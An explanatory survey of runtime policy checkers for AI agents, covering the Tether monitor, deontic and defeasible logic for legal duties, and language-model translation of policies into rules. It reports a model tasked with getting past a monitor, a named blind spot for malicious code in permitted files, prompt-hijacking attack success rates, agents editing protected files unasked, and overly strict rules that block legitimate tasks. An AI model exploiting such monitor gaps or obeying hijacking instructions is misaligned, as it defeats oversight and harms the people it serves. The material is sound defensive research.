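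The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do, particularly if it starts a script. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and records which files it opens. It then converts this record into a list of simple actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

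The proofs use induction. Suppose the company wants to be sure that the agent never takes in anything labelled "Secret", the highest of four levels. Tether also keeps a label for the agent, which rises to the level of whatever the agent reads. This label starts below "Secret". Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise it, and the policy denies both when the source is "Secret". So if the label is below "Secret" before an allowed action, it is still below "Secret" afterwards, and therefore stays there after any number of allowed actions. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such invariants for a policy of 24 rules, including that "Secret" data never leaves the local machine. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, so relying on them doesn't require trusting the model.

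The proofs cover the simple actions but not the step from a command's recorded behaviour to those actions. The team tested that step with random file operations and with a language model told to get past the monitor. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of the software as the researchers found and closed gaps.

The researchers then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of programming and system administration. Tether blocked all 344 hostile runs and 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, blocked 91.6% of the hostile runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave Auto Mode Tether's policy, it blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether did, but it also blocked slightly fewer of the hostile ones (89.2%).

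Most of Tether's false alarms came from agents editing protected system files without being asked to, and a company may well want to know about those edits. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which also opens secret files. Tether can't detect whether the agent used the contents of those files, so it treats them as used.

The 344 hostile runs included only those in which Tether could follow every action, so they exclude attacks that work through databases or background processes. Tether can block those channels altogether, but this hinders agents that need them. It cannot catch an agent that writes malicious code into a file the agent is allowed to edit, because the sequence of actions is the same as in honest work.

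## What must a logic express before it can check an action against law?

A policy engine decides whether an action may go ahead. Law also imposes duties to act, so an airline can break the flight regulation by doing nothing. A program that checks conduct against law needs rules that state what someone must do, when the duty applies and what follows from a breach.

### What legal rules contain

Deontic logic, the logic of norms, adds three operators to ordinary logic. O(p) means that p is obligatory, F(p) that p is forbidden, and P(p) that p is permitted. A prohibition is a duty not to do something, so F(p) is the same as O(¬p), where ¬ means "not".

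*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if a rule explicitly allows it. A building-site sign that reads "No admittance. Authorised personnel only" gives authorised staff a strong permission, which is an exception to the ban. A policy engine with default deny requires a strong permission for every action, while law usually leaves people free to do whatever it doesn't forbid.

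An exception may depend on a definition. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic code that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. A program can't identify the second rule as an exception to the first until someone adds that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a definition of "unsafe", such as moving within a metre of another object. The amended flight regulation contains a definition of this kind in its list of extraordinary circumstances.

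A logic must express which rule prevails when two conflict. It must also express contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise only because someone breached another duty, such as paying interest on a late payment. It needs to represent waivers, which release someone from a duty, as when US law excuses banks from reporting large transactions by certain exempt customers. It also needs to represent when duties begin and end, and who bears the burden of proof, since that determines who loses when a fact is missing. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh (2025), in *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning*, point out that deontic logic was developed for duties, temporal logic for when they start and stop, and defeasible logic for exceptions and conflicts.

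Simpler policies may need a less expressive logic. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports that ordinary first-order logic plus the three deontic operators was enough for one institution's policies, which include rules such as "Students must register before classes begin". The paper presents this as a lower bound, not a proof. The flight regulation is harder to express because it has exceptions and a burden of proof.

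### Adding an exception to a general rule

In classical logic, the airline's duty and one of its exceptions might look like this:

```
cancelled      →  must_pay
extraordinary  →  ¬must_pay
```

If volcanic ash grounds a flight, both conditions are true, so the airline must pay and also need not pay. The denied-boarding rules in the refund policy returned IMPOSSIBLE because of a contradiction like this.

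The regulation requires the airline to prove that the circumstances were extraordinary. If we repaired the first rule by adding "and ¬extraordinary", nobody would be paid until someone had proved that the circumstances were ordinary. We would also have to rewrite the general rule for every new exception.

In classical logic, new information never invalidates a conclusion, but legal reasoning requires that it can. A lawyer who knows only that an airline cancelled a flight concludes that it must pay, then drops that conclusion on learning that volcanic ash caused the cancellation. Defeasible logics allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way. Prolog's `not` also does so to a limited extent, because it succeeds whenever the program fails to prove the statement being negated.

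### Chisholm's puzzle

Duties that arise from breach cause a different problem, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described in 1963. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, set it out like this:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: `O(go)`
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming: `O(go → tell)`
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them: `¬go → O(¬tell)`
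4. Jones doesn't go: `¬go`

The four sentences are consistent in English but contradictory in Standard Deontic Logic, the oldest system in the field. Jones ought to go, and it ought to be that he tells if he goes, so one of the logic's axioms gives O(tell). The last two sentences give O(¬tell). Under another axiom, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

The same problem arises with the airline's duties. It ought to pay on time, and if it does, it ought not to add interest. If it doesn't pay on time, it ought to add interest. Once it misses the deadline, the logic implies both that it ought to add interest and that it ought not to.

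Writing the second sentence as `go → O(tell)` removes the contradiction but makes the sentence nearly meaningless, because in classical logic an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. Since Jones stays at home, "if he goes, he ought to tell them" would be true, but so would "if he goes, he ought to rob them". *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) therefore treats a conditional duty as a separate kind of statement that classical implication can't replace.

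Separating the duties in time doesn't always help either. Gupta and colleagues cite a version in which all the duties apply at the same moment: there ought to be no dogs, no warning sign if there are no dogs, and a warning sign if there are dogs.

A logic must also distinguish a duty that arises after a breach from an exception, which makes the act legal. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) illustrate the difference in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* with rules for a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. A white fence inland is still a breach, though a milder one, and encoding the colour rule as an exception ("a fence is allowed if it is white") would wrongly make it legal. By the sea, a fence of any colour is legal. Similarly, an airline that pays late is still in breach even if it adds interest.

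Logicians have proposed many general solutions, and some produce new absurdities. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, examined a system that its designers had revised several times between 1997 and 2022. Suppose a student who can get only an A or a B ought to get the A, and one who can get only a C or a D ought to get the C. Both students therefore ought to get an A or a C. The system's axioms extend that duty to a student who can get any of the four grades, and keep it in force if the student can't get an A, because a C would still satisfy it. So a student who can't get an A ought to get a C, even though a B is available. The proof assistant Lean confirmed the derivation.

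A checker can work without a general theory of duty if the author writes down, for each duty, what the law requires after a breach.

### Defeasible Deontic Logic

Defeasible Deontic Logic lets authors do this, and it also handles exceptions. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a ranking of rules. It uses these building blocks:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `a → b` | Strict rule: if a, then always b |
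| `a ⇒O b` | Defeasible rule: if a, then b is normally obligatory |
| `a ⇒P b` | Defeasible rule: if a, then b is normally permitted |
| `a ~> ¬b` | Defeater: if a, then block the conclusion b, without establishing its opposite |
| `r2 > r1` | Superiority: r2 prevails if the two rules conflict |
| `b ⊗ c` | Compensation: b is obligatory, and if it is breached, c is |

Strict rules suit definitions that have no exceptions, while defeaters suit exceptions that merely release someone from a duty. Governatori and colleagues encode an Australian law that bans credit activities without a licence and sets a penalty of 2,000 units. They use the compensation operator to put the ban and the penalty in one rule, and a second, superior rule permits the activity for anyone with a licence.

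To prove that q is obligatory, the program first looks for an applicable rule with q as its conclusion. A rule is applicable if all its conditions hold. If q comes later in a compensation chain, every earlier duty in the chain must also be in force and breached.

The program then collects every rule that attacks this conclusion, including defeaters. For each one, it must show either that one of the rule's conditions fails or that an applicable rule supporting q is superior to it. The superior rule need not be the one that started the proof, so several rules can support a conclusion together. None of this is necessary if the facts already state that q is obligatory.

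The procedure is fast: doubling the size of the theory roughly doubles the time needed to compute all its conclusions. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* shows this for the basic logic, and Governatori and colleagues show that it still holds with obligations, permissions and compensation. The result applies to rules without variables, so the program must first copy a rule about "any booking" for each booking it considers. A checker that tests a single booking needs only one copy.

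### The compensation rule in full

Suppose national law gives the airline 14 days to pay compensation and requires interest after that. The simplified regulation then becomes:

```
r1: cancelled                            ⇒O  pay_on_time ⊗ pay_with_interest
r2: informed_two_weeks_before            ~>  ¬pay_on_time
r3: extraordinary, unavoidable           ~>  ¬pay_on_time
r4: replacement_offered                  ~>  ¬pay_on_time
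r5: replacement_offered, outside_limits  ⇒O  pay_on_time ⊗ pay_with_interest

r5 > r4
```

The first rule is the general duty, and the next three are exceptions. Rule r5 restores the duty if the replacement flight leaves too early or arrives too late.

In the first case, the airline tells a passenger about the cancellation four days before departure and offers a replacement that arrives five hours late, which is outside the limits. Nobody has shown that the cause was extraordinary. After 14 days, the airline has not paid. The facts are therefore `cancelled`, `replacement_offered`, `outside_limits` and `¬pay_on_time`.

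Rule r1 applies, so there is a case for payment. Rules r2, r3 and r4 attack it. Rule r2 fails because the notice came too late, and r3 fails because nobody has established its conditions. Rule r4 is a defeater and does apply, but r5 beats it because r5 also applies, is superior to r4, and itself imposes the obligation, as a rule must to beat a defeater. Every attack fails, so the airline had a duty to pay on time. It breached that duty, so the next duty in the chain, `pay_with_interest`, now applies. If the agent proposes to pay €400 without interest, the checker should return the call.

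The second case differs only in that volcanic ash closed the airspace and the airline has proved that no reasonable measure would have avoided the cancellation. Rule r3 now applies. Rule r5 still beats r4, but no rule beats r3, so the airline has no duty to pay on time. It also has no duty to pay interest, even without a separate exception, because the chain continues only from a duty that was in force.

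People could disagree about whether an airline that pays late with interest has complied. Governatori and colleagues give a similar example, in which a customer misses a deadline, fails to pay 5% interest and finally pays 10%. The customer has violated two of three rules if each duty has its own rule, but has complied to a lower degree if a single rule contains the whole chain of duties. An airline that wants to count its late payments should therefore log every step of the chain, not just the final result.

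### When "not proved" counts as false

The procedure treats an unproved condition as one that doesn't hold. In the compensation rules, this affects three predicates differently:

| Missing fact | What the checker concludes | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| `extraordinary` | r3 doesn't apply, so the duty to pay stands | airline |
| `outside_limits` | r5 doesn't apply, so the replacement excuses the airline | passenger |
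| `pay_on_time` | the airline breached its duty, so it owes interest | airline |

The first result is correct, because the burden of proof is on the airline. The second lets the airline escape payment just because nobody recorded when the replacement landed. To reverse this, the author can delete r5 and change the conditions of r4 to `replacement_offered, within_limits`. The two versions give different verdicts only when the time is missing, so tests on complete records would not reveal the difference.

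In the third result, interest comes due too early. In the version of the logic that Governatori and colleagues define, a duty counts as breached unless the facts show that someone performed it. On the day after the cancellation, the airline still has almost two weeks to pay, but `pay_on_time` is not yet a fact, so the checker would already report that interest is due. Because the logic does not track time, either the surrounding program has to wait until the deadline has passed before it checks for interest, or whoever writes the rules has to require an explicit record of non-payment.

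If the checker required proof that every exception was false, instead of counting "not proved" as false, it would err in the opposite direction. An unknown cause would leave the claim undecided, and a passenger might wait months while the airline looked for the operations log.

Answer set programming, another family of rule languages, lets the rule writer choose each time whether failure to prove a condition is enough to treat it as false. Gupta and colleagues explain that `not p` is true if the program can't prove p, while `-p` is true only if the program can prove that p is false. If the program can prove neither `extraordinary` nor `-extraordinary`, it is unknown whether the cause was extraordinary. The airline's checker could pay such claims by default, in line with the burden of proof, or first send them to a person for review within a short deadline.

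### AgenticRei's case against Cedar and Rego

AgenticRei, the prototype that refuses any action no rule permits, can also attach duties to the actions it allows. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, an agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the head of security. When the agent proposes the installation, the engine returns both the permission and the duty. A separate component records the duty with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline.

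A second example is a bank's payments agent. One rule prohibits high-value payments, and another permits them if the agent presents an approval from the treasury. A meta-policy (a rule about rules) gives the permission priority. Approved payments carry a duty to file a report with the US authorities within 15 days. A dispensation, AgenticRei's term for a waiver, lifts this duty if the recipient belongs to an exempt class, and a second meta-policy ranks the dispensation above the duty.

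Looking up duties adds little delay. Each decision takes less than 10 milliseconds, including the lookup. The engine itself needs less than one millisecond, and the rest is communication between programs. The prototype doesn't yet verify approvals cryptographically. It only checks that the named issuer is trusted under the policy.

Joshi and colleagues argue that engines such as Cedar and Rego can't express these constructs. That is true of the languages' built-in features, but authors can often get the same effect in another way:

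| Construct | Substitute in Cedar or Rego | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Duty after a permitted action | Rego can return the duty as data; with Cedar, application code has to add it | the company has to write its own deadline tracking |
| Waiver | an extra condition wherever the duty is created | every new waiver changes that code |
| Priority between two rules | an `unless` clause in a Cedar forbid, or a `not` condition in Rego | whoever writes the general rule has to include every exception |
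| Classes of data, such as all health records | Cedar's groups inside groups | the application has to keep the groups up to date |
| Approval from a named issuer | a comparison with the issuer's name in the request | the application has to verify the issuer first |
| Duty after a breach | a fact such as `payment_late` | other code has to detect the breach |

The compensation rule shows how far this can go. Its five rules and one ranking can be condensed into a single condition for when the airline must pay:

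```
cancelled
and not informed_two_weeks_before
and not (extraordinary and unavoidable)
and (not replacement_offered or outside_limits)
```

If missing facts count as false, this single condition gives the same verdicts on the basic duty as the defeasible version. Cedar could evaluate it in a `when` clause, provided the application passes in the facts. But the single condition is harder to maintain. If a court adds an exception to r3, the author has to find the right pair of brackets, and it is no longer clear from a refusal which exception caused it. The defeasible version also lets a project add an exception without editing head office's prohibition, which is useful in a company where head office and individual projects write separate rules.

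The substitutes are weakest on duties, because Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny". AgenticRei reliably issues duties and tracks their deadlines, but like a trace monitor, it can't make an agent perform them, so enforcement depends on alarms and audits.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the richer language lacks tools for finding conflicts between policies in advance, whereas a solver can compare two sets of Cedar policies for every possible request. They also write that the people writing the rules need expertise in both governance and logic. Language models also make errors when they write such rules. Their bank example shows how easy it is to get a rule wrong. According to the text, the duty to report applies to payments above a threshold, but the printed permission tests only for the treasury's approval. As printed, the duty would also apply to small approved payments.

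### A supervisor for an agent that learns

Researchers tried using this kind of logic to check actions at runtime before language-model agents became common. In 2021, Neufeld and co-authors built a "normative supervisor" for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. At every step, the supervisor translates the situation and the norms into Defeasible Deontic Logic. A theorem prover then works out which actions comply, and the agent picks the best of them.

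Their test was the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player earns points for eating ghosts. In Neufeld's later version, the only duty is to be "benevolent". Eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person, which counts as not being benevolent. The prover has to apply both definitions to derive that a particular move is forbidden.

Neufeld also used the prover during training, to penalize the agent whenever it chose a forbidden move. The table shows the results of 1,000 games on a small board with one ghost:

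| Use of the norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor during play | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalties during training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Supervision alone prevented every violation, but the agent played badly because it had learned the game without the rule and the supervisor kept blocking its moves. Training alone left about one violation every seven games. With both, the agent had the most wins and ate only one ghost, which it hit just as it swallowed the pellet that made ghosts edible. The board had only 15 squares, so these results are weak evidence about other agents. But they suggest that a company should tell its agent the rules as well as enforce them, so that the agent doesn't keep planning actions it can't take.

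Hatschka and colleagues later replaced the supervisor's logic with answer set programming. Such a program describes the possible situations, and a solver returns the consistent ones, called answer sets. Violating a hard constraint rules out an answer set, while violating a weak constraint adds a penalty with a given weight and level of importance. The solver looks for the answer set with the lowest penalties, starting with the highest level.

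This gives a simple way to rank duties. In one example, a mother has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. The duty to help the child is at level 3 and the promise is at level 2. A hard constraint rules out doing both, so in the only remaining answer set, she helps the child.

The agent also played on a larger board with two ghosts, neither of which it was allowed to eat. It ate 0.031 ghosts per game under Hatschka and colleagues' supervisor, compared with 0.043 under the original, and the average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. Both supervisors nearly eliminated the violations, so the choice between the two logics mattered less than having a supervisor. The drawback of the new method is that even a simple duty can require many constraints. For example, "Do not eat the ghost" becomes a list of forbidden moves for different positions of the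 player and the ghost.

Gupta and colleagues use answer sets differently, writing each duty as a hard constraint that a breach switches off. In Chisholm's puzzle, Jones's staying at home cancels the constraint that he must go, which leaves only the duty not to tell the neighbours. This avoids the contradiction, but ordinary exceptions switch off constraints in the same way. An airline that used this method would need a separate label for breaches, or its log would record a late payment the same way as one that was never due.

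### When every available action breaches a rule

Sometimes no action complies with all the rules. Suppose the airline owes compensation by the end of the day, but its security policy forbids payments to bank accounts it has not verified, and the passenger's account is still unverified. The agent can either pay and break the security policy or wait and make the airline miss the deadline.

The outcome depends on the engine. Cedar would refuse the payment because a forbid overrides any permit. This in effect ranks the security policy above the legal deadline, though perhaps nobody decided that it should.

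Without a ranking, Defeasible Deontic Logic would instead let conflicting rules block each other. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park where one rule bars vehicles and another requires emergency vehicles to enter. If neither rule is superior, an ambulance is neither forbidden nor obliged to enter, so both entering and staying out are weakly permitted. A checker that allowed everything not provably forbidden would let the airline's payment through because two rules about it conflicted. Standard Deontic Logic does worst, since two contradictory duties make everything obligatory.

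A checker should therefore detect conflicts explicitly. Neufeld's supervisor does this with a "lesser evil" module. If no action complies, the module scores each action by how much of the norm system it would violate and lets the agent choose only among those that would violate the least.

Someone has to decide how to compare violations of any two legal duties, because this is a legal question and the solver can't determine the answer. If the duties are on different levels, as in the example of the sick child, no number of minor breaches can outweigh a major one. Minor breaches can add up when the duties are weighted on a single level. Hatschka and colleagues show how to set the weights so that three small duties together equal one large one.

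Engesser and Ciabattoni add uncertainty about the facts. In their example, a self-driving car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, a rule with a weight of 1. It must not move right if a cyclist is there, a rule with a weight of 2. The car can't tell whether there is a cyclist. In the worst case, moving right breaks the rule with weight 2 and staying put breaks the rule with weight 1, so the car stays put, even though moving would have broken no rule if there was no cyclist. They prove that a MaxSAT solver, a standard kind of optimizer, can find the best decision for problems in which the rules depend only on what the agent believes. They have not yet implemented the method.

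Weights also handle duties that follow a breach. If the airline pays late with interest, it has broken one duty, and if it pays late without interest, it has broken two. The second outcome scores worse as long as both duties have positive weights. Neufeld's training method treats a duty to perform one action as a strict ban on all others, so an agent that fails in its first duty gets the same penalty whether or not it makes amends.

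Neufeld raises the further difficulty that some conflicts are the agent's own fault. A parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital deserves no penalty for speeding. But if an agent's earlier choices led to the conflict, it may deserve a penalty whatever it does next. In the airline's case, the agent might have asked for the bank details two weeks earlier.

Pac-Man has to move or stand still at every step, but a customer-service agent can usually hand the case to a person. However, the agent may miss the deadline while waiting for an answer. The airline's checker should therefore report the conflict when the security policy first blocks the payment, while there is still time to verify the account.

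## What goes wrong when a language model turns a written policy into rules?

A logic that can express exceptions and duties is only useful once someone has written the policy in it. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) notes that experienced coders reportedly manage only four or five pages a day. Language models are much faster, but a rule they write can run without errors and still mean something different from the policy.

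### Six kinds of error

A missing clause is hard to notice because every rule that remains may be correct. Horner and colleagues had models translate part of an Australian code on how phone companies handle complaints. Under the code, a company may close a complaint only with the customer's consent or after complying with one of three other clauses. One translation had a permission for each of these four cases but lacked the prohibition behind them:

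```
complaint  ⇒O  ¬close_complaint
```

A checker that denies by default would still refuse all other closures, but one that allows whatever no rule forbids would let the company close every complaint.

A model can also reverse a rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a telecom policy that requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. The model wrote a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent has a reason to send one.

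Other rules have the wrong scope. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets members of her band download a new album. If the application stores only a role such as "band member" for each user, members of any band can download it. One airline policy that Yu and colleagues used says that basic economy flights "cannot be modified". The model turned this into a ban on the function that updates a reservation's flights. But agents also use that function to change the cabin, which the policy allows, so passengers with basic economy tickets could no longer upgrade.

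A language model can write rules that apply an exception too broadly. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical manufacturer that hires a medical provider to examine its machine operators. The GDPR lets health professionals process medical data for this purpose. The generated rules treated the whole programme as one activity, so the exception also covered the manufacturer's HR department, which wanted employees' anxiety scores and medication records for staff planning.

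In another of their cases, the generated rules turned a procedure into a condition of a right. A customer asks a company for a copy of her data. The company should verify her identity before sending anything, but her right to the data doesn't depend on this check. The rules made `identity_verified` a condition of the right, so under them she had no right until the company finished checking. An airline would make the same mistake if it added `account_verified` to the conditions of `compensation_due`. Its agent could then reject a valid claim because nobody had checked the passenger's bank details.

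Finally, a rule can block the only action that would satisfy it. A retail policy in Yu and colleagues' study requires agents to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model applied this rule to every tool, including the two that look up a customer by email or by name and postcode. Those lookups are the only way to authenticate anyone, so no conversation could get past the first step.

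A program can detect this deadlock without consulting the policy, since a rule that nobody can satisfy is wrong under any policy. Whether the other five are errors depends on the policy's text.

### How NOMOS finds rules that cannot work

NOMOS turns a written policy into a checker for tool calls in four passes. It splits the document into clauses, has a language model propose rules for each clause, tests and repairs the proposals, and writes out the surviving rules with a log of its changes. Only the second pass uses a language model, which in the main experiments was Gemma 4 26B, a small model that a company can run on its own machines.

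The model can only complete the phrase "block when" with a predicate from a fixed list and name the tools that the rule should guard. A program then works out whether the rule is a ban or a precondition. In an earlier version without this restriction, the model sometimes reversed rules. People have to prepare the predicates for each domain, along with two tables that list which tools can satisfy each predicate and which arguments it reads.

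With these tables and the list of tools, the third pass needs only simple comparisons. If a rule guards a tool that would satisfy it, NOMOS removes that tool from the rule and keeps the rest. This repairs the authentication deadlock, because the agent can look up the customer but still can't cancel an order before doing so. Yu and colleagues counted the defects in the proposals for two domains:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
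|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| The predicate reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can satisfy the predicate | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools without a good reason | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (36.7%) | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |

The model turned each policy into rules five times, so one misread sentence can account for several defects. The percentages therefore don't show how much of the policy the model got wrong. NOMOS then removed duplicates and rules that appeared in fewer than three of the five runs, which left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

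Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks for a separate set of proposals. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for airlines and 3 of the 5 for retail could never work properly. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the agent authenticated the user, but the airline domain has no authentication tool.

The checks examine one rule at a time, so they miss some deadlocks. For example, NOMOS accepts two rules even when each guards the tool the other needs.

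The reversed telecom rule also passes these checks, since it names a real tool and a condition that can change. To find such errors, NOMOS also takes recorded conversations in which an agent without a checker completed its task, and works out which calls the new rules would have refused. The reversed rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in these conversations. The same predicate guarded the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it would have refused none of the 44 calls.

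Such a replay can reveal false refusals but not missing rules, because a missing rule produces no refusals. It can also miss some false refusals, since NOMOS flags a rule for a given tool only if the rule refuses at least 90% of the calls to that tool. The rule based on a misreading of "basic economy" refused a smaller share, so NOMOS did not flag it.

### Fewer violations, counted against a partial list

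Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They counted how many of the calls that changed something, such as a booking or an order, broke the policy:

| | Without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the checker, which refused 226 attempts. The agent still completed more tasks (47.6%, up from 39.2%), because a forbidden change usually makes a task fail in this benchmark. In retail, the share of completed tasks stayed about the same. With Llama 3.3 70B as the airline agent, violations fell from 86.9% to 7.1%, but that agent made only 28 changes in 250 conversations.

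These figures cover only part of each policy. Violations were counted using a separate set of handwritten rules, which covered 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses. Breaking any other clause counted as compliance. The retail set originally had only 9 rules, which gave a violation rate of 3.3% with NOMOS. An audit then found that two clauses were missing, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Adding them raised the rate to 6.9%, because NOMOS had no rules for these clauses either.

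The number of violations counted also depends on how the policy is interpreted. The airline policy requires the user's confirmation before any change, and the researchers assumed that each "yes" covers one change. If a "yes" covers all the changes the agent has just listed, the violation rate without NOMOS drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, while the rate with NOMOS stays at 2.6%.

Comparing two sets of rules can't reveal a mistake that both contain. When Yu and colleagues checked 228 airline calls that NOMOS would have refused, the handwritten rules refused all of them too. But both sets of rules misread the basic economy clause in the same way. The researchers found the error only when they had a language model judge a smaller sample of refusals and then examined the cases where it disagreed with the rules. At least 4 of the 43 airline refusals in that sample blocked cabin changes that the policy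 permits.

### The cost in legitimate work

The researchers also used the hijacking benchmark AgentDojo. It has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each of its four domains and compiled it:

| Domain | Successful attacks, without → with NOMOS | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
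| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The agent became almost useless on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The main rule there lets it write only to people and channels that the user has named. But ordinary Slack tasks often involve a channel or link that the agent finds by reading messages, and so do attacks.

With an earlier version of the Slack rules, the agent completed 57.1% of ordinary tasks, but 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. One rule checked for an argument called `recipient` in tools that have no such argument. The rule applied its ban only when its predicate was true, so it never blocked anything. Repairing it stopped the attacks but cut task completion to 14.3%, so the earlier completion rate was higher partly because the rule had no effect.

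Yu and colleagues also compared NOMOS with Progent, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for every user request. On the banking tasks, with the same small model, 5.6% of attacks succeeded against Progent and none against NOMOS. Progent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks and NOMOS completed 70.8%. That difference could be due to chance because there were only 16 tasks.

Progent's failures all came from basing its policy on the user's request, which may not identify the recipient. For example, "pay the bill, like last month" doesn't name an account. The rule in NOMOS comes from the written policy and allows payments only to recipients whom the user named or who appear in the account's history. The rule also blocked a legitimate bill payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made a payment that the attacker had requested,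 and the rule allowed it because the recipient was known.

NOMOS's own developers made this comparison, and they could run only the automatic version of Progent. Progent's developers reported that 1.0% of attacks on that version succeeded in their own tests.

### Translating statutes

Company policies for agents mostly set conditions for actions. Statutes also contain rights, exceptions and duties to act, and Nguyen and colleagues examined how models handle these in the GDPR. One model invented a case and wrote a formal rule and the relevant facts. Four other model-based agents then scored the result and returned comments until the average score passed 70 out of 100. Six annotators selected 120 clear cases from 400 results that passed, and a legal expert reviewed them.

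The models did well when the law listed the conditions for a right. Under the GDPR, people can take their data to another service if the company processes it automatically and on the basis of consent or a contract. In one case, a fitness app offered a customer only screenshots and PDF summaries. The generated rule produced the correct result, that she had the right whether or not the company respected it.

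The models handled absolute rights badly because their rules let other interests outweigh these rights, which the law does not allow. They also applied narrow exceptions too broadly, as in the case of the manufacturer. They had trouble with violations by omission because they often failed to record that something had not happened. The same problem would arise with an airline rule about passengers who received no notice.

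Some rules wrongly required a separate fact to show that each exception did not apply. They gave the right answer only because the model had also supplied all those facts.

The study can't give an error rate because the annotators chose the cases for clarity. But all the failures had passed the four automated reviewers, which is a reason not to use language models as the only check.

Horner and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the models' rules for 22 passages of the phone code with 52 rules that experts had written in Defeasible Deontic Logic. OpenAI's o3 wrote 57 rules. They matched the conclusions of 44 of the experts' rules (84.6%), but matched both the conclusion and the conditions of only 36 (69.2%). A version of GPT-4o with extra training also fully matched 36 but wrote only 45 rules, so fewer of its rules were unmatched. Both models date from 2025 or earlier. In this comparison,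 the models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly, so they were better at recognizing what the law requires than at stating when it applies.

A rule that didn't match the experts' version was not always wrong. Under one clause, a company must explain its priorities to customers who are unhappy with the time limits or who ask for urgent treatment. The experts' rule covered only the unhappy customers, so models that covered both groups lost points.

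The models also connected rules from different passages poorly. The rule on closing complaints refers to compliance with other clauses. The models created a predicate for this compliance but never wrote a rule that could make it true, so the permission to close a complaint could never apply. They also used different names for the same condition, such as `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`, which a rule engine treats as unrelated.

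### Solver checks and majority votes

A schema check would catch a misspelt predicate, and a solver can find rules that contradict each other or never apply. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used both checks on Cedar policies that Gemini 3 Pro had written for an agent working with medical records. If a policy failed, Gemini got the errors and tried again. Another language model judged whether the policies matched the original text.

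The source policy had 88 rules, and earlier researchers had written checks for 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues applied the generated policies to recordings of ordinary tasks that the agent had carried out under those handwritten checks. The policies blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that the generated policies cover more of the source policy than the handwritten checks do. That may be true, but a policy that refused every change would have blocked all 86 runs, and they did not measure how much legitimate work the generated policies would prevent. A policy can have valid syntax and no contradictions and still be far too strict.

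A majority vote among translations removes occasional errors, but as with Amazon's guardrail, it doesn't remove a misreading that most of the translations share. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) tested such a vote on security requirements for Amazon's cloud. In 5 of the 20 cases that experts reviewed, the winning formula would have allowed a violation.

### Translating the rule back into English

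People who can't read code can compare a policy with an English version of its rules, and Amazon's fidelity report supports this kind of review. A common automated alternative has a model translate a rule's formula into English and back into logic, then checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. A wrong rule can pass this check, because a faithful English version of it translates back into the same wrong rule.

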